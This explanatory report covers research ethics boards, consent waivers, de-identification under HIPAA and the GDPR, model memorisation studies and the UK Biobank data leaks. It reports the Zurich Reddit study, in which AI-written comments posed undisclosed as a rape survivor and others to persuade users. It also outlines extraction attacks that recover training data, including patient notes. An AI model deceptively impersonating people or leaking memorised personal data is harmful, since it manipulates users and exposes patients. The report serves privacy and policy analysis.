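Boards don't have to follow the committee's advice. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues reviewed research guidelines and academic literature and found that the condition remains unclear and that authors interpret it differently. The definition of "minimal risk" compares a study's risks with those of daily life and routine medical examinations, but SACHRP has acknowledged that boards reviewing similar studies apply it inconsistently.

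### Studies that need no waiver

Exempt studies don't need a waiver because most of the Common Rule doesn't apply to them. The 2018 revision has eight exempt categories, including ordinary classroom research, many surveys, taste tests, and brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to take part. According to UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, the revision changed five of the six earlier exemptions and added two.

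The most important category for personal data is 46.104(d)(4), which covers secondary research, meaning research that reuses information collected for another purpose. A study can qualify in any of four ways.

| Ground for exemption | Example | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The information is publicly available | A linguist copies posts and usernames from an open forum | None from this exemption |
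| The researcher records it so that nobody is readily identifiable | A sociologist reads school files but notes only ages and grades | No contacting or re-identifying people |
| HIPAA already regulates the researcher's use | A hospital's own doctors study its patients' records | Patient authorisation or a HIPAA waiver |
| A federal agency reuses information that the government collected for other work | An agency studies its own benefit claims | Federal privacy and records laws |

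Under the third ground, the Common Rule doesn't apply to the heart failure study if the hospital's own cardiologists do the work, and the only review is for the HIPAA waiver. If HIPAA doesn't cover the university's researchers, they can't use this exemption and will need waivers under both HIPAA and the Common Rule.

The first ground has no limit on how sensitive the information is or how many people it concerns, so it covers a million posts about depression as well as a list of senators. Before 2018 the exemption applied only to data that existed when the study began. The revision dropped that condition, so researchers can now plan to collect posts written after the study begins.

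The regulations don't specify who decides that a study is exempt. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, from the HHS office that oversees the Common Rule, recommend that investigators not decide on their own, because they have a conflict of interest. This is only advice, so an institution can let researchers judge their own studies.

### How strict are the boards?

There seem to be no national figures for how often American boards grant or refuse waivers, or how often they reject studies. The number of studies under review is also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found errors in the federal register of boards. Its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes one organisation with eight boards that entered their combined number of studies for each board, which multiplied its apparent workload by eight.

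#### The undercover test

The closest thing to an experiment is an undercover test that GAO ran between January 2008 and March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a medical device company whose only address was a mailbox, forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, and wrote a vague plan to test a device that women would receive after surgery. The device matched several federal examples of significant-risk products. The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, which review research for organisations they don't belong to.

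One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, such as simplifying the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level. The board described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The fake company had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and nobody checked the FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance. The other two boards asked for details the investigators couldn't invent, including the results of the supposed animal tests. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the forged licence.

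The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered it with HHS through an online form. A real company sent the board a plan for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. HHS officials said three employees handled about 300 registrations and about 300 applications from institutions promising to follow the rules each month.

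ProPublica identified the board that approved the fake study as Coast IRB, which later closed. The investigators deliberately chose boards with lighter paperwork, so one failure among three boards doesn't show how often boards fail in general. They also tested approval of a device trial rather than a consent waiver. Still, a board that grants a HIPAA waiver relies heavily on the researcher's written promises to destroy the data and not reuse it, and those promises are harder to check than an entry in a public database.

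#### Commercial boards and inspections

According to GAO's 2023 report, the share of research on certain experimental drugs that independent boards reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021.

Critics worry that independent boards want to please the companies that pay them. Four of these boards told GAO that they took about a week to begin reviewing a study, while three institutional boards took three to eight weeks. The faster start isn't proof of carelessness, because independent boards often have paid members who meet weekly, while many university boards rely on busy volunteers. Universities also have conflicts of interest, since they want the grants that research brings. GAO cites a survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict of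 interest had voted on the study concerned.

There are too few inspections to show which kind of board does better. OHRP completed an average of seven a year between 2010 and 2021, although more than 1,600 organisations ran boards under its oversight, and the FDA averaged 133. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, and in 7% of its inspections of independent boards. OHRP found that boards had broken the rules in 52% of its 29 routine inspections. The FDA may be missing problems, because its inspectors read the files of no more than three studies, while OHRP's read 30 to 50.

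Neither agency had measured whether boards protect people, and GAO has not yet marked any of its four recommendations as fully carried out. The FDA's own review found that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect in 2023 and 2024. The agency now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

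### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread between people online. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. It hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

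According to the paper, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. *Forbes* reported that Facebook had added "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. The ethics board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided it had nothing to review. It concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

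Although Hancock had helped design the experiment, the board based its conclusion on who had handled the data. The conclusion was legally plausible, but it meant that no university board considered whether the experiment was acceptable.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that a board could properly have approved the study with a waiver of consent. She was probably right, because Facebook constantly changes what users see, the measured effect was tiny and a warning would have affected how people posted. But a board would also have had to consider whether to tell the 689,003 users afterwards, which Facebook could have done by sending them a message.

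### The Zurich study on Reddit

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed a study of whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debate. The researchers ran it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them without telling anyone. Some comments claimed to come from a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some, another model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the user being answered, based on that user's earlier posts. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

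The forum's moderators revealed the study in April 2025, after the researchers had contacted them. The university said its ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but the committee's advice wasn't binding. The moderators also complained that the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

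The researchers had a real argument for secrecy, because people who know they are debating a machine may respond differently. American law didn't apply, but its practicability test shows the argument's weakness. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's old debates, without experimenting on unsuspecting users. That method is less realistic, but it can be used to answer much of the same question. It's also hard to call the risk minimal when a machine pretends to be a rape survivor while talking to people who may be survivors themselves.

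Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can reject a study, and researchers must normally get approval before changing an approved plan. These two rules would have addressed the main failures in Zurich more directly than a stricter definition of research.

### The Havasupai blood samples

Asking for consent isn't enough if researchers then interpret it too broadly. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. Tribe members understood that the samples were for diabetes research. But the consent form referred to "behavioral/medical disorders", and researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestry. The ancestry work suggested that the tribe's forebears had come from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's account that it originated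 in the canyon.

Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 during a student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 people and return the samples. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the form covered the later studies. The researchers could point to the words "medical disorders" on the form, but people told that a project is about diabetes will read those words with diabetes in mind.

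The current Common Rule would help in some ways. Consent forms must now disclose whether researchers might remove identifiers from samples and reuse them without asking again. The rule also leaves in force any tribal law that gives participants more protection. But if the form includes that disclosure, later researchers may be able to study the samples without a waiver once the identifiers are removed. Removing identifiers also does little to protect a small tribe when the published findings concern the whole group.

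### The case for waivers

These three cases do not show that boards should stop granting consent waivers. No board waived consent for the Facebook experiment, the Havasupai had signed consent forms, and the Zurich committee had no binding power. When boards do grant waivers, the scientific reasons can be strong.

The Canadian stroke registry was an extreme case of consent bias. In 2009 Michelle Kho and colleagues looked for the same problem in 17 studies of medical records, covering 161,604 eligible patients. About 67% had agreed to the use of their records. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, race, education, income or health, but the direction of the difference varied between studies, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. The varied results also mean that asking for consent won't distort every study by much, so a board should ask for evidence that bias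 is likely in the study it is reviewing.

Sometimes individual consent would change what a study tests. In 2013 Susan Huang and colleagues compared ways of preventing infection among more than 74,000 intensive care patients in 43 hospitals. They randomly assigned whole hospitals to different routines under a waiver of consent. Bloodstream infections fell by 44% where staff treated every patient with antiseptic washes and nasal ointment, compared with 1% where they only screened patients and isolated carriers. If many patients had refused, the study could not have shown what happens when a ward treats everyone. The washes were low-risk products that hospitals already used.

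The FDA has accepted this kind of reasoning for the trials it regulates. It used to allow research without consent mainly in emergencies, but a final rule now lets ethics boards waive consent for minimal-risk trials too.

### What a review of training data could look like

Both American rules don't cover most AI companies. If lawmakers wanted ethics boards to review training data, they could adapt the Common Rule's five conditions. A board might then review, for example, a company's plan to train a model on a year of its users' chatbot conversations and several billion web pages.

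| Condition | Users' conversations | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Doubtful, since people discuss illness and divorce and the model may repeat passages | Met for most pages, but not for leaked files or posts about named private people |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Hard to show, because the app can ask | Easy to show, because the company can't contact most people |
| Identifiable data needed | Mostly not, so the company should first remove what it can | Needed for some facts about public figures, rarely for anyone else |
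| No harm to rights or welfare | Not met for anyone who opted out or whom the company promised not to include | Depends partly on whether people can get pages excluded before training |
| Information afterwards | A message in the app | A public, searchable list of sources |

The company would probably need consent for the conversations and could get a waiver for most of the web pages. It might make the consent-bias argument, that a model trained only on volunteers' conversations would serve everyone else badly, but it should have to support this with evidence. It could, for example, run a small study of how the conversations of people who consent differ from those of people who don't.

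Copying the American system unchanged would not produce this result. Its exemption for publicly available information would exempt the web pages from review, including the pages that most need it. Under the Common Rule, boards also should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". That limit makes sense for a heart failure study, because without it a board could block research whose likely policy conclusions it disliked. But many of the risks of AI training come from what the finished model can do. A data board could reasonably leave most of those risks to other regulators, but it would have to consider whether the model might reveal facts about the people in its training data, or help someone find them.

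A board could review each source of data once, and again if the company changed the source or its purpose, instead of reviewing every training run. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks to reach final approval, which seems manageable for a project that takes months.

GAO's findings suggest three further requirements. A regulator should assign the board, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. The board should be able to inspect samples of the data, because a written description can be as misleading as the fake device company's paperwork. The board should also publish how many requests it approves, changes and refuses, which would give the public more information than anyone now has about consent waivers in American research.

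## Data treated as no longer personal

An organisation can escape most data protection laws by showing that its data identify nobody, just as American researchers can avoid ethics review by working with records that don't readily identify anyone. The organisation then needs no exemption, so a lot depends on what counts as proof under each law.

### Anonymous, pseudonymised and de-identified data

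Suppose a hospital record holds a patient's name, birth date, town and diagnoses. If the hospital replaces the name with the code X417 and keeps a separate list matching codes to names, the record is pseudonymised. The GDPR still applies to it, certainly for the hospital, which has the list. If the hospital instead publishes only the number of heart failure patients it treated last year, that figure is anonymous and falls outside the GDPR. For cases in between, the test in Recital 26 of the GDPR is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given cost, time and the available technology.

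"De-identified" is an American term for data that meet HIPAA's standard, which is easier to satisfy than the European test for anonymity. A de-identified record can still describe one patient's illnesses in detail. The hospital may also put a code on the record and keep the key, so the same record can be de-identified under HIPAA but only pseudonymised under European law.

| Term | Example | Test | Does the law still apply? |
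|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous data (EU) | A count of patients | Nobody could identify a person by reasonably likely means | No |
| Pseudonymised data (EU) | A record under a code, with the key stored elsewhere | Linking the record to a person takes additional information, which the controller keeps separately | Yes for the key holder, and sometimes not for others |
| De-identified data (US) | A record without HIPAA's eighteen identifiers | The list method or the expert method | HIPAA does not |
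| Limited data set (US) | A record with no name but with a birth date and town | The hospital has removed the direct identifiers | Yes, but researchers need no patient authorisation |

Under HIPAA's list method, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, face photographs, all parts of a date except the year, and places smaller than a state. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it must group everyone aged 90 or over together. Diagnoses, prescriptions and test results are not on the list, so they can stay in the record.

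Under the expert method, someone with statistical training decides that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the analysis. This lets a hospital keep details that the list would remove, such as exact admission dates, if the expert is satisfied with the other precautions. The rule gives no figure for "very small". The hospital chooses the expert, and no regulator has to approve the result.

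A limited data set can keep dates, towns and full postcodes. It remains protected health information, and the hospital may release it only for research, public health or health-care operations. The data use agreement must forbid the recipient from identifying or contacting the patients.

### How many people share a birth date?

A small calculation shows how much difference a birth date makes. Take a town of 20,000 people and assume that:

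- residents are spread evenly over 80 birth years
- half are men and half are women
- every birthday is equally likely, ignoring leap days

There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, nearly three for each of the town's 20,000 residents. The probability that none of the other 19,999 residents shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^19,999, or about 0.71. So about 14,200 residents have a combination of birth date and sex that no one else in town shares.

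Birth year and sex alone give 80 × 2 = 160 combinations, and about 125 people share each one, so these two details don't single anyone out.

Real towns are less even, with fewer people in their late seventies than in their forties and births clustered slightly in some months. This unevenness lowers the overall share of unique residents a little but makes the oldest residents easier to identify.

An attacker can put a name to a unique record only with a list that matches names to birth dates. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used it to find Governor William Weld's record in hospital data that had no names. She later estimated that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle's 2006 estimate was 63%.

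In a limited data set from this town, removing names does little to protect most patients, so their protection depends mostly on the signed agreement. The list method handles dates and places much better, but it doesn't remove the medical history. Seven yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population and unrelated to the others, produce 128 combinations, or about one for each person in a group of 125. Real medical facts overlap more than this, but a rare diagnosis narrows the group much faster than a fact true of half the population.

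### A lawsuit in Chicago and a fine in France

The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google the records of adult patients from 2010 to 2016 so that Google could develop software to predict outcomes such as readmission. The records had no names but included treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes from which the hospital had removed identifiers. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the hospital in 2015, sued in 2019. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, he argued that Google could identify patients by comparing the dates with its data on users' movements.

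In July 2023 a federal appeals court held that Dinerstein had no standing to sue, because he had not alleged that Google had tried to identify him and the hospital's agreement with Google forbade it. The court therefore never decided whether the hospital had removed enough identifying information. Its reasoning fits the American rule that federal courts hear only claims of concrete injury, but patients have little chance of discovering an attempt by Google to identify them.

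The French company Cegedim Santé sells software that doctors use to manage appointments, records and prescriptions. The company collected medical histories from some of the practices that use it and passed them to clients for health studies, treating the data as anonymous. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, did not accept that the data were anonymous and fined the company €800,000 in September 2024.

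The records omitted names and gave a year of birth instead of a full date. But each patient of a given doctor had a single identifier, so the company could add new visits to the same record over the years. The records also included sex, occupation category, medical history, prescriptions and sick leave. The CNIL concluded that someone could single out patients and re-identify them by reasonable means, so the data were only pseudonymised. The company had therefore needed authorisation or another legal route for a health database, and had neither. The CNIL also found that the company had unlawfully collected insurance reimbursement histories through its software.

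Neither case turned on anyone actually having been identified. In the United States that ended the claim, while in France the possibility was enough.

### Personal for one holder and not for another

The CNIL could judge Cegedim's data from the position of the company that held the histories. That judgement is harder when one organisation keeps the key and another receives only the coded records. The EU's highest court addressed this situation in September 2025, in a dispute over a failed bank.

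In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court disagreed, but the Court of Justice of the EU set that judgment aside on appeal, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

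The judges held that a personal opinion is information about the person who holds it, so the comments were personal data when the SRB collected them. They also held that coded data are not personal for everyone in all cases. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the ruling, this depends on factors such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The duty to tell people who will receive their data, however, depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it owed them that information even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned Regulation 2018/1725 (EUR-Lex, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025), which governs EU institutions but defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

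Mondaq points out that the ruling could put some pseudonymised training data outside the GDPR. Suppose a hospital gives an AI developer 40,000 coded records and keeps the key. The hospital still needs a legal basis and must tell patients about the developer. The developer might have no obligations to the patients if it has no reasonable way to identify them. But if the records include birth dates and towns, a voter roll or marketing database may be enough to identify patients, and the developer would find it hard to argue that it can't buy one.

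#### The Council's article

The European Commission wanted to write a version of this idea into the GDPR's definition of personal data and to give itself the power to set technical criteria. The regulators opposed both proposals in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). IAPP reported that they wanted a definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that they objected to the Commission deciding by itself what falls outside the law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the head of the EDPS said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

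National governments dropped the new definition but kept part of its content. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposed a separate article on pseudonymisation and called for an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the October version, now Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that third party passes the data to someone who can identify them, the third party is again processing personal data. A company that processes data on another's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR.

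The rule on passing data along improves on the Commission's text, which made the data personal "only for those third parties" able to identify someone. Under that text, a data broker could have sold coded records to a buyer who held the missing information, and the broker would have owed no duties. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), instead applied the GDPR to both the sender and the buyer.

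The same draft lets controllers consider legal prohibitions when they assess whether anyone could identify a person, so a ban on re-identification could help make data non-personal. That is reasonable for a supervised hospital researcher, but a ban does little to stop a recipient who is willing to break it and unlikely to be caught.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, which also covers cookies and trade secrets. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, so the proposed article may still change.

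### South Korea's gateway

South Korea took a simpler approach, which Min contrasts with the EU's in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*. South Korea allows data to be used in research without consent if it is pseudonymised. In the EU, a developer first needs a legal basis, such as legitimate interest, and pseudonymisation helps to justify the use. South Korea's regulator issued revised pseudonymisation guidelines on 31 March 2026.

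South Korean law counts almost anything done by scientific methods as research, so people's protection depends mostly on how well their data is pseudonymised. Scatter Lab, which made the chatbot Iruda, never met the pseudonymisation condition because it left names and phone numbers in its training messages.

The country's Supreme Court widened this gateway in July 2025. Customers of the mobile operator SK Telecom had asked the company to stop pseudonymising their data for research, under a statutory right to make organisations suspend their use of personal information. Two lower courts agreed with the customers, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision, reasoning that pseudonymisation reduces the risk of identification and that the right to suspension does not cover it.

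The ruling protects research datasets from consent bias. But a company usually pseudonymises its customers' data because it wants to use them for something new, and the SK Telecom customers objected to that use. Once the data are pseudonymised, the statute also removes the rights of access, correction and deletion, so customers can't refuse beforehand or withdraw afterwards. European law gives people a right to object in many of the same situations, with an exception for research in the public interest, which seems a better balance.

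### How models memorise records

Legislators designed all these tests for records, which have fields that can be deleted or replaced with a code. A trained model has no such fields, though it may have memorised some of the records it was trained on.

Storing an exact passage is sometimes the easiest way for a model to predict the next token, and a model is more likely to do this when the passage is repeated in its training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that language models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Medical notes are especially prone to repetition because doctors copy old notes into new ones, so the repeated text is often specific to one patient.

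Researchers have a standard definition of memorisation, which *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies to health records. A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if two things are true:

- somewhere in the training data, the passage follows a particular run of k tokens
- given those k tokens, the model writes the passage when it always picks the most probable next token

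For a patient record, the k tokens might cover the first few years of someone's history, and the passage might be the diagnosis that followed.

This definition assumes that the attacker has the preceding text and reads from left to right, but neither has to be true. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines models that fill in gaps anywhere in a text. An attacker can supply the words on both sides of a missing phone number and ask for the number, an attack that an audit testing only continuations would miss.

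Safety training doesn't reliably prevent extraction either. In 2023 researchers spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data, partly by asking it to repeat one word forever. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which models with public weights could reconstruct some copyrighted books almost completely. These were famous books that are constantly quoted online. An ordinary patient's record is in one sense harder to extract, because it appears in far fewer places.

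#### A model trained on doctors' notes

The most worrying evidence about health records comes from *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with about nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names. The researchers then asked the model to write notes about patients, giving it varying amounts of information, from facts a casual acquaintance might know to fragments of the patient's latest note.

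When the prompt gave a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children, the model recovered very little text and did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. When the prompt gave the patient's name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9% of the model's outputs copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes, drawing on nearly three different notes on average. Anyone who sees an appointment reminder may know these details.

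The model also revealed diagnoses without copying the text. To separate memorisation from good guesses based on age and sex, the researchers matched patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

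This is close to a worst case, because the training data kept names and included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Some of the copying was also harmless, since 36% of the matching tokens were standard wording such as "negative for chest pain". But a controlling partner who knows when someone saw the doctor is a realistic attacker, and might look for a diagnosis such as abortion.

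#### A model trained on coded events

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues found much less leakage from a different kind of model. They trained a small model on 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a de-identified American hospital database. The model saw sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, but no free text. It has the same basic design as Foresight, the model that NHS England put on hold.

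The researchers ran three tests:

- They gave the model part of a patient's history and asked it to continue. At best it did 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients in the training data than on others.
- They gave it just enough of a history to single out one patient with depression, without mentioning depression. At its best-performing stage, the model predicted depression in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for others.
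- They trained a second copy with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record, which the model could learn only by memorising. Its AUROC for recovering the labels reached 0.549, slightly better than guessing.

To check that the third test worked, the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and it recovered the labels almost perfectly. That makes the weak result for the main model more convincing. But they acknowledge that the depression test could miss memorisation, because the prompts were short and the diagnosis may come later than the part of the record the model generated.

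| | Ronaghi and colleagues | Stibbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Doctors' notes with names | Coded events without names |
| Patients | 26,948 | 228,508 |
| Size of the model | About 9 billion parameters | 49.5 million parameters |
| Parameters per token of patient data | About 9 | About 0.17 |
| Result | Frequent copying if the attacker knows visit details | Weak memorisation, with no reliable disclosure about individuals |

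The comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. The larger model had already learned from general text, so not all its parameters were available for storing notes. Still, the smaller model had little room to store individual histories and contained no names for an attacker to search for. The health-record model tested in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) also used structured events, and the tests include measures of the risk to each patient, which an average can hide.

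### When is a model anonymous?

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

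A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents that a regulator can examine. The EDPB expects the documents to cover how the developer chose and filtered sources, the training method, any limits on outputs, and tests against known attacks. It expects stricter testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's own staff use. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous.

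Ronaghi and colleagues' model would clearly fail. The model of coded events might pass, but a regulator should ask for tests with longer prompts and a separate analysis of patients with rare histories. The average AUROC can be close to 0.5 even if the model has stored a few patients' records.

Limiting memorisation during training gives stronger evidence than looking for it afterwards. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise as the model learns, so that including or excluding any one example can change the probability of a given result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance for failure. A lower ε means more privacy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way with an ε of 2, which gives a factor of about 7.4. Google prompted it with 50-token openings from its training documents and found no detectable memorisation.

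With this protection, VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The protection also applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. If a patient's HIV diagnosis appears in fourteen notes, about the average number per patient in Ronaghi's data, a guarantee for each sequence protects the patient much less. A hospital would need a guarantee for each patient, which requires more noise or more patients. Removing duplicates and names reduces performance less and would probably have prevented much of the copying that Ronaghi's team found, though it offers no guarantee.

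HIPAA has no equivalent test. Its list method makes little sense for a set of weights, though an expert could in principle certify that the risk of extracting a patient's data from a model is very small. In practice, a hospital can avoid the question by de-identifying the records before training, because HIPAA then doesn't regulate the model.

The EU could end up with a similar gap if the SRB ruling covers training data. Suppose the developer with the 40,000 coded records persuades a regulator that it can't identify the patients. It trains a model without any duties under the GDPR and then publishes the weights. A patient's former husband, who knows her birth date and when she was in hospital, can try to recover the rest of her history from the model. The Council's rule on passing data to someone who can identify a person would bring the developer back under the GDPR if a memorised record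 counts as data the developer has passed on. The Council's text doesn't settle that point, but it should, because otherwise the developer would have no reason under data protection law to run an extraction test before release.

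## Controlled access, contracts and penalties

Coded records can often still be traced to individuals, so patients depend on how recipients handle the data. Data holders and regulators have five main safeguards once the data has been shared.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data use agreement | Breaches that the recipient reports or that show up in its publications | Misuse by someone who keeps quiet |
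| Secure data environment | Which account logged in, what it ran and, if someone checks outgoing files, what it tried to remove | Who was really using the account, and whether the approved purpose was a good one |
| Audit | Weak security, missing paperwork, data in the wrong place | A copy that nobody shows the auditor |
| Deletion duty | Recipients who never confirm deletion | Recipients who confirm it falsely or forget a backup |
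| Penalty | Nothing directly, though fear of one may prompt recipients to report problems | Anything that nobody detects |

HIPAA's agreements for sharing limited data sets depend heavily on trust. If a hospital learns that a recipient keeps breaking the agreement, it must try to stop the breaches and, if that fails, cut off the data and report the recipient to HHS. But the rule doesn't require hospitals to check for breaches, so hospitals that don't will rarely have any to report.

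### The UK Biobank exposures

UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers' data, has a stricter contract that bars institutions from passing the data on and requires them to delete their copies when a project ends, normally after three years. Each institution certifies its own compliance every year. UK Biobank also compares published papers with the approved project and checks that the authors were registered to use the data. These checks can catch a researcher who publishes on an unapproved subject, but they would not reveal that a student had sold a file.

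#### Files on GitHub

From 2012 to 2024 UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download data to their own computers. Journals often ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers posted participants' data on GitHub along with the code. *The Guardian* reported in March 2026 that UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

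The newspaper identified one volunteer's record using two easily known facts. UK Biobank replied that the volunteer had cooperated, and that it knew of nobody identified against their will in 14 years. This is limited reassurance, because someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. A contract is of little use when the data holder can't identify or reach the researcher, yet according to medConfidential, those were the only cases in which UK Biobank sent legal notices.

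#### Listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. According to the oversight committee's report, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers that seemed relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download, but three offered data on individual participants.

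One of the three listings advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses, though the seller's screenshots showed only a sample. The data had no names, addresses or exact birth dates. UK Biobank traced the listings to approved projects by the codes that stood in for participants. Two hospitals admitted that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The user was a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other. In the third case, UK Biobank traced the screenshot to one hospital's project and the dataset to another's, and nobody had explained the mismatch by June.

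The data left through a gap in UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, which had replaced most downloads in 2024. The platform blocked researchers from downloading the original files but let them download files they had created, because they need their results for papers. UK Biobank believes that the sellers modified participants' data and then exported the modified files. No one checked outgoing files. UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, a widely used checklist covering data, projects, people, settings and outputs, but it had taken "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications.

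People had noticed the gap before the sellers used it. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) said in March that the platform seemed to have no output checking. UK Biobank was already buying an automated system, having estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep GP records off the platform until checks were in place, but hospital diagnoses stayed on it. Ministers later directed the NHS to supply the GP records.

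UK Biobank's own internet monitoring missed all the listings, and its platform supplier flagged unusual downloads only after they had happened. Without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales.

#### The response

UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April, and Alibaba removed the listings. The platform closed on 23 April, and UK Biobank banned four hospitals. It then wrote to about 425,000 participants, of whom 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. The committee found UK Biobank had been too slow to tell its board and its participants.

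UK Biobank's own contractor obtained participants' data linked to one listing, so at least one seller could supply the data, although UK Biobank believes that nobody bought it. The committee acknowledged that it depended heavily on the hospitals' accounts, which it had little chance to verify.

The ICO's criminal investigators looked into whether a third party had unlawfully obtained or disclosed personal data. That offence carries only a fine, which the ICO would struggle to collect from a student in China. UK Biobank has also weakened the case by insisting, according to medConfidential, that participants' hospital records are not personal data. If that were right, the offence would not apply.

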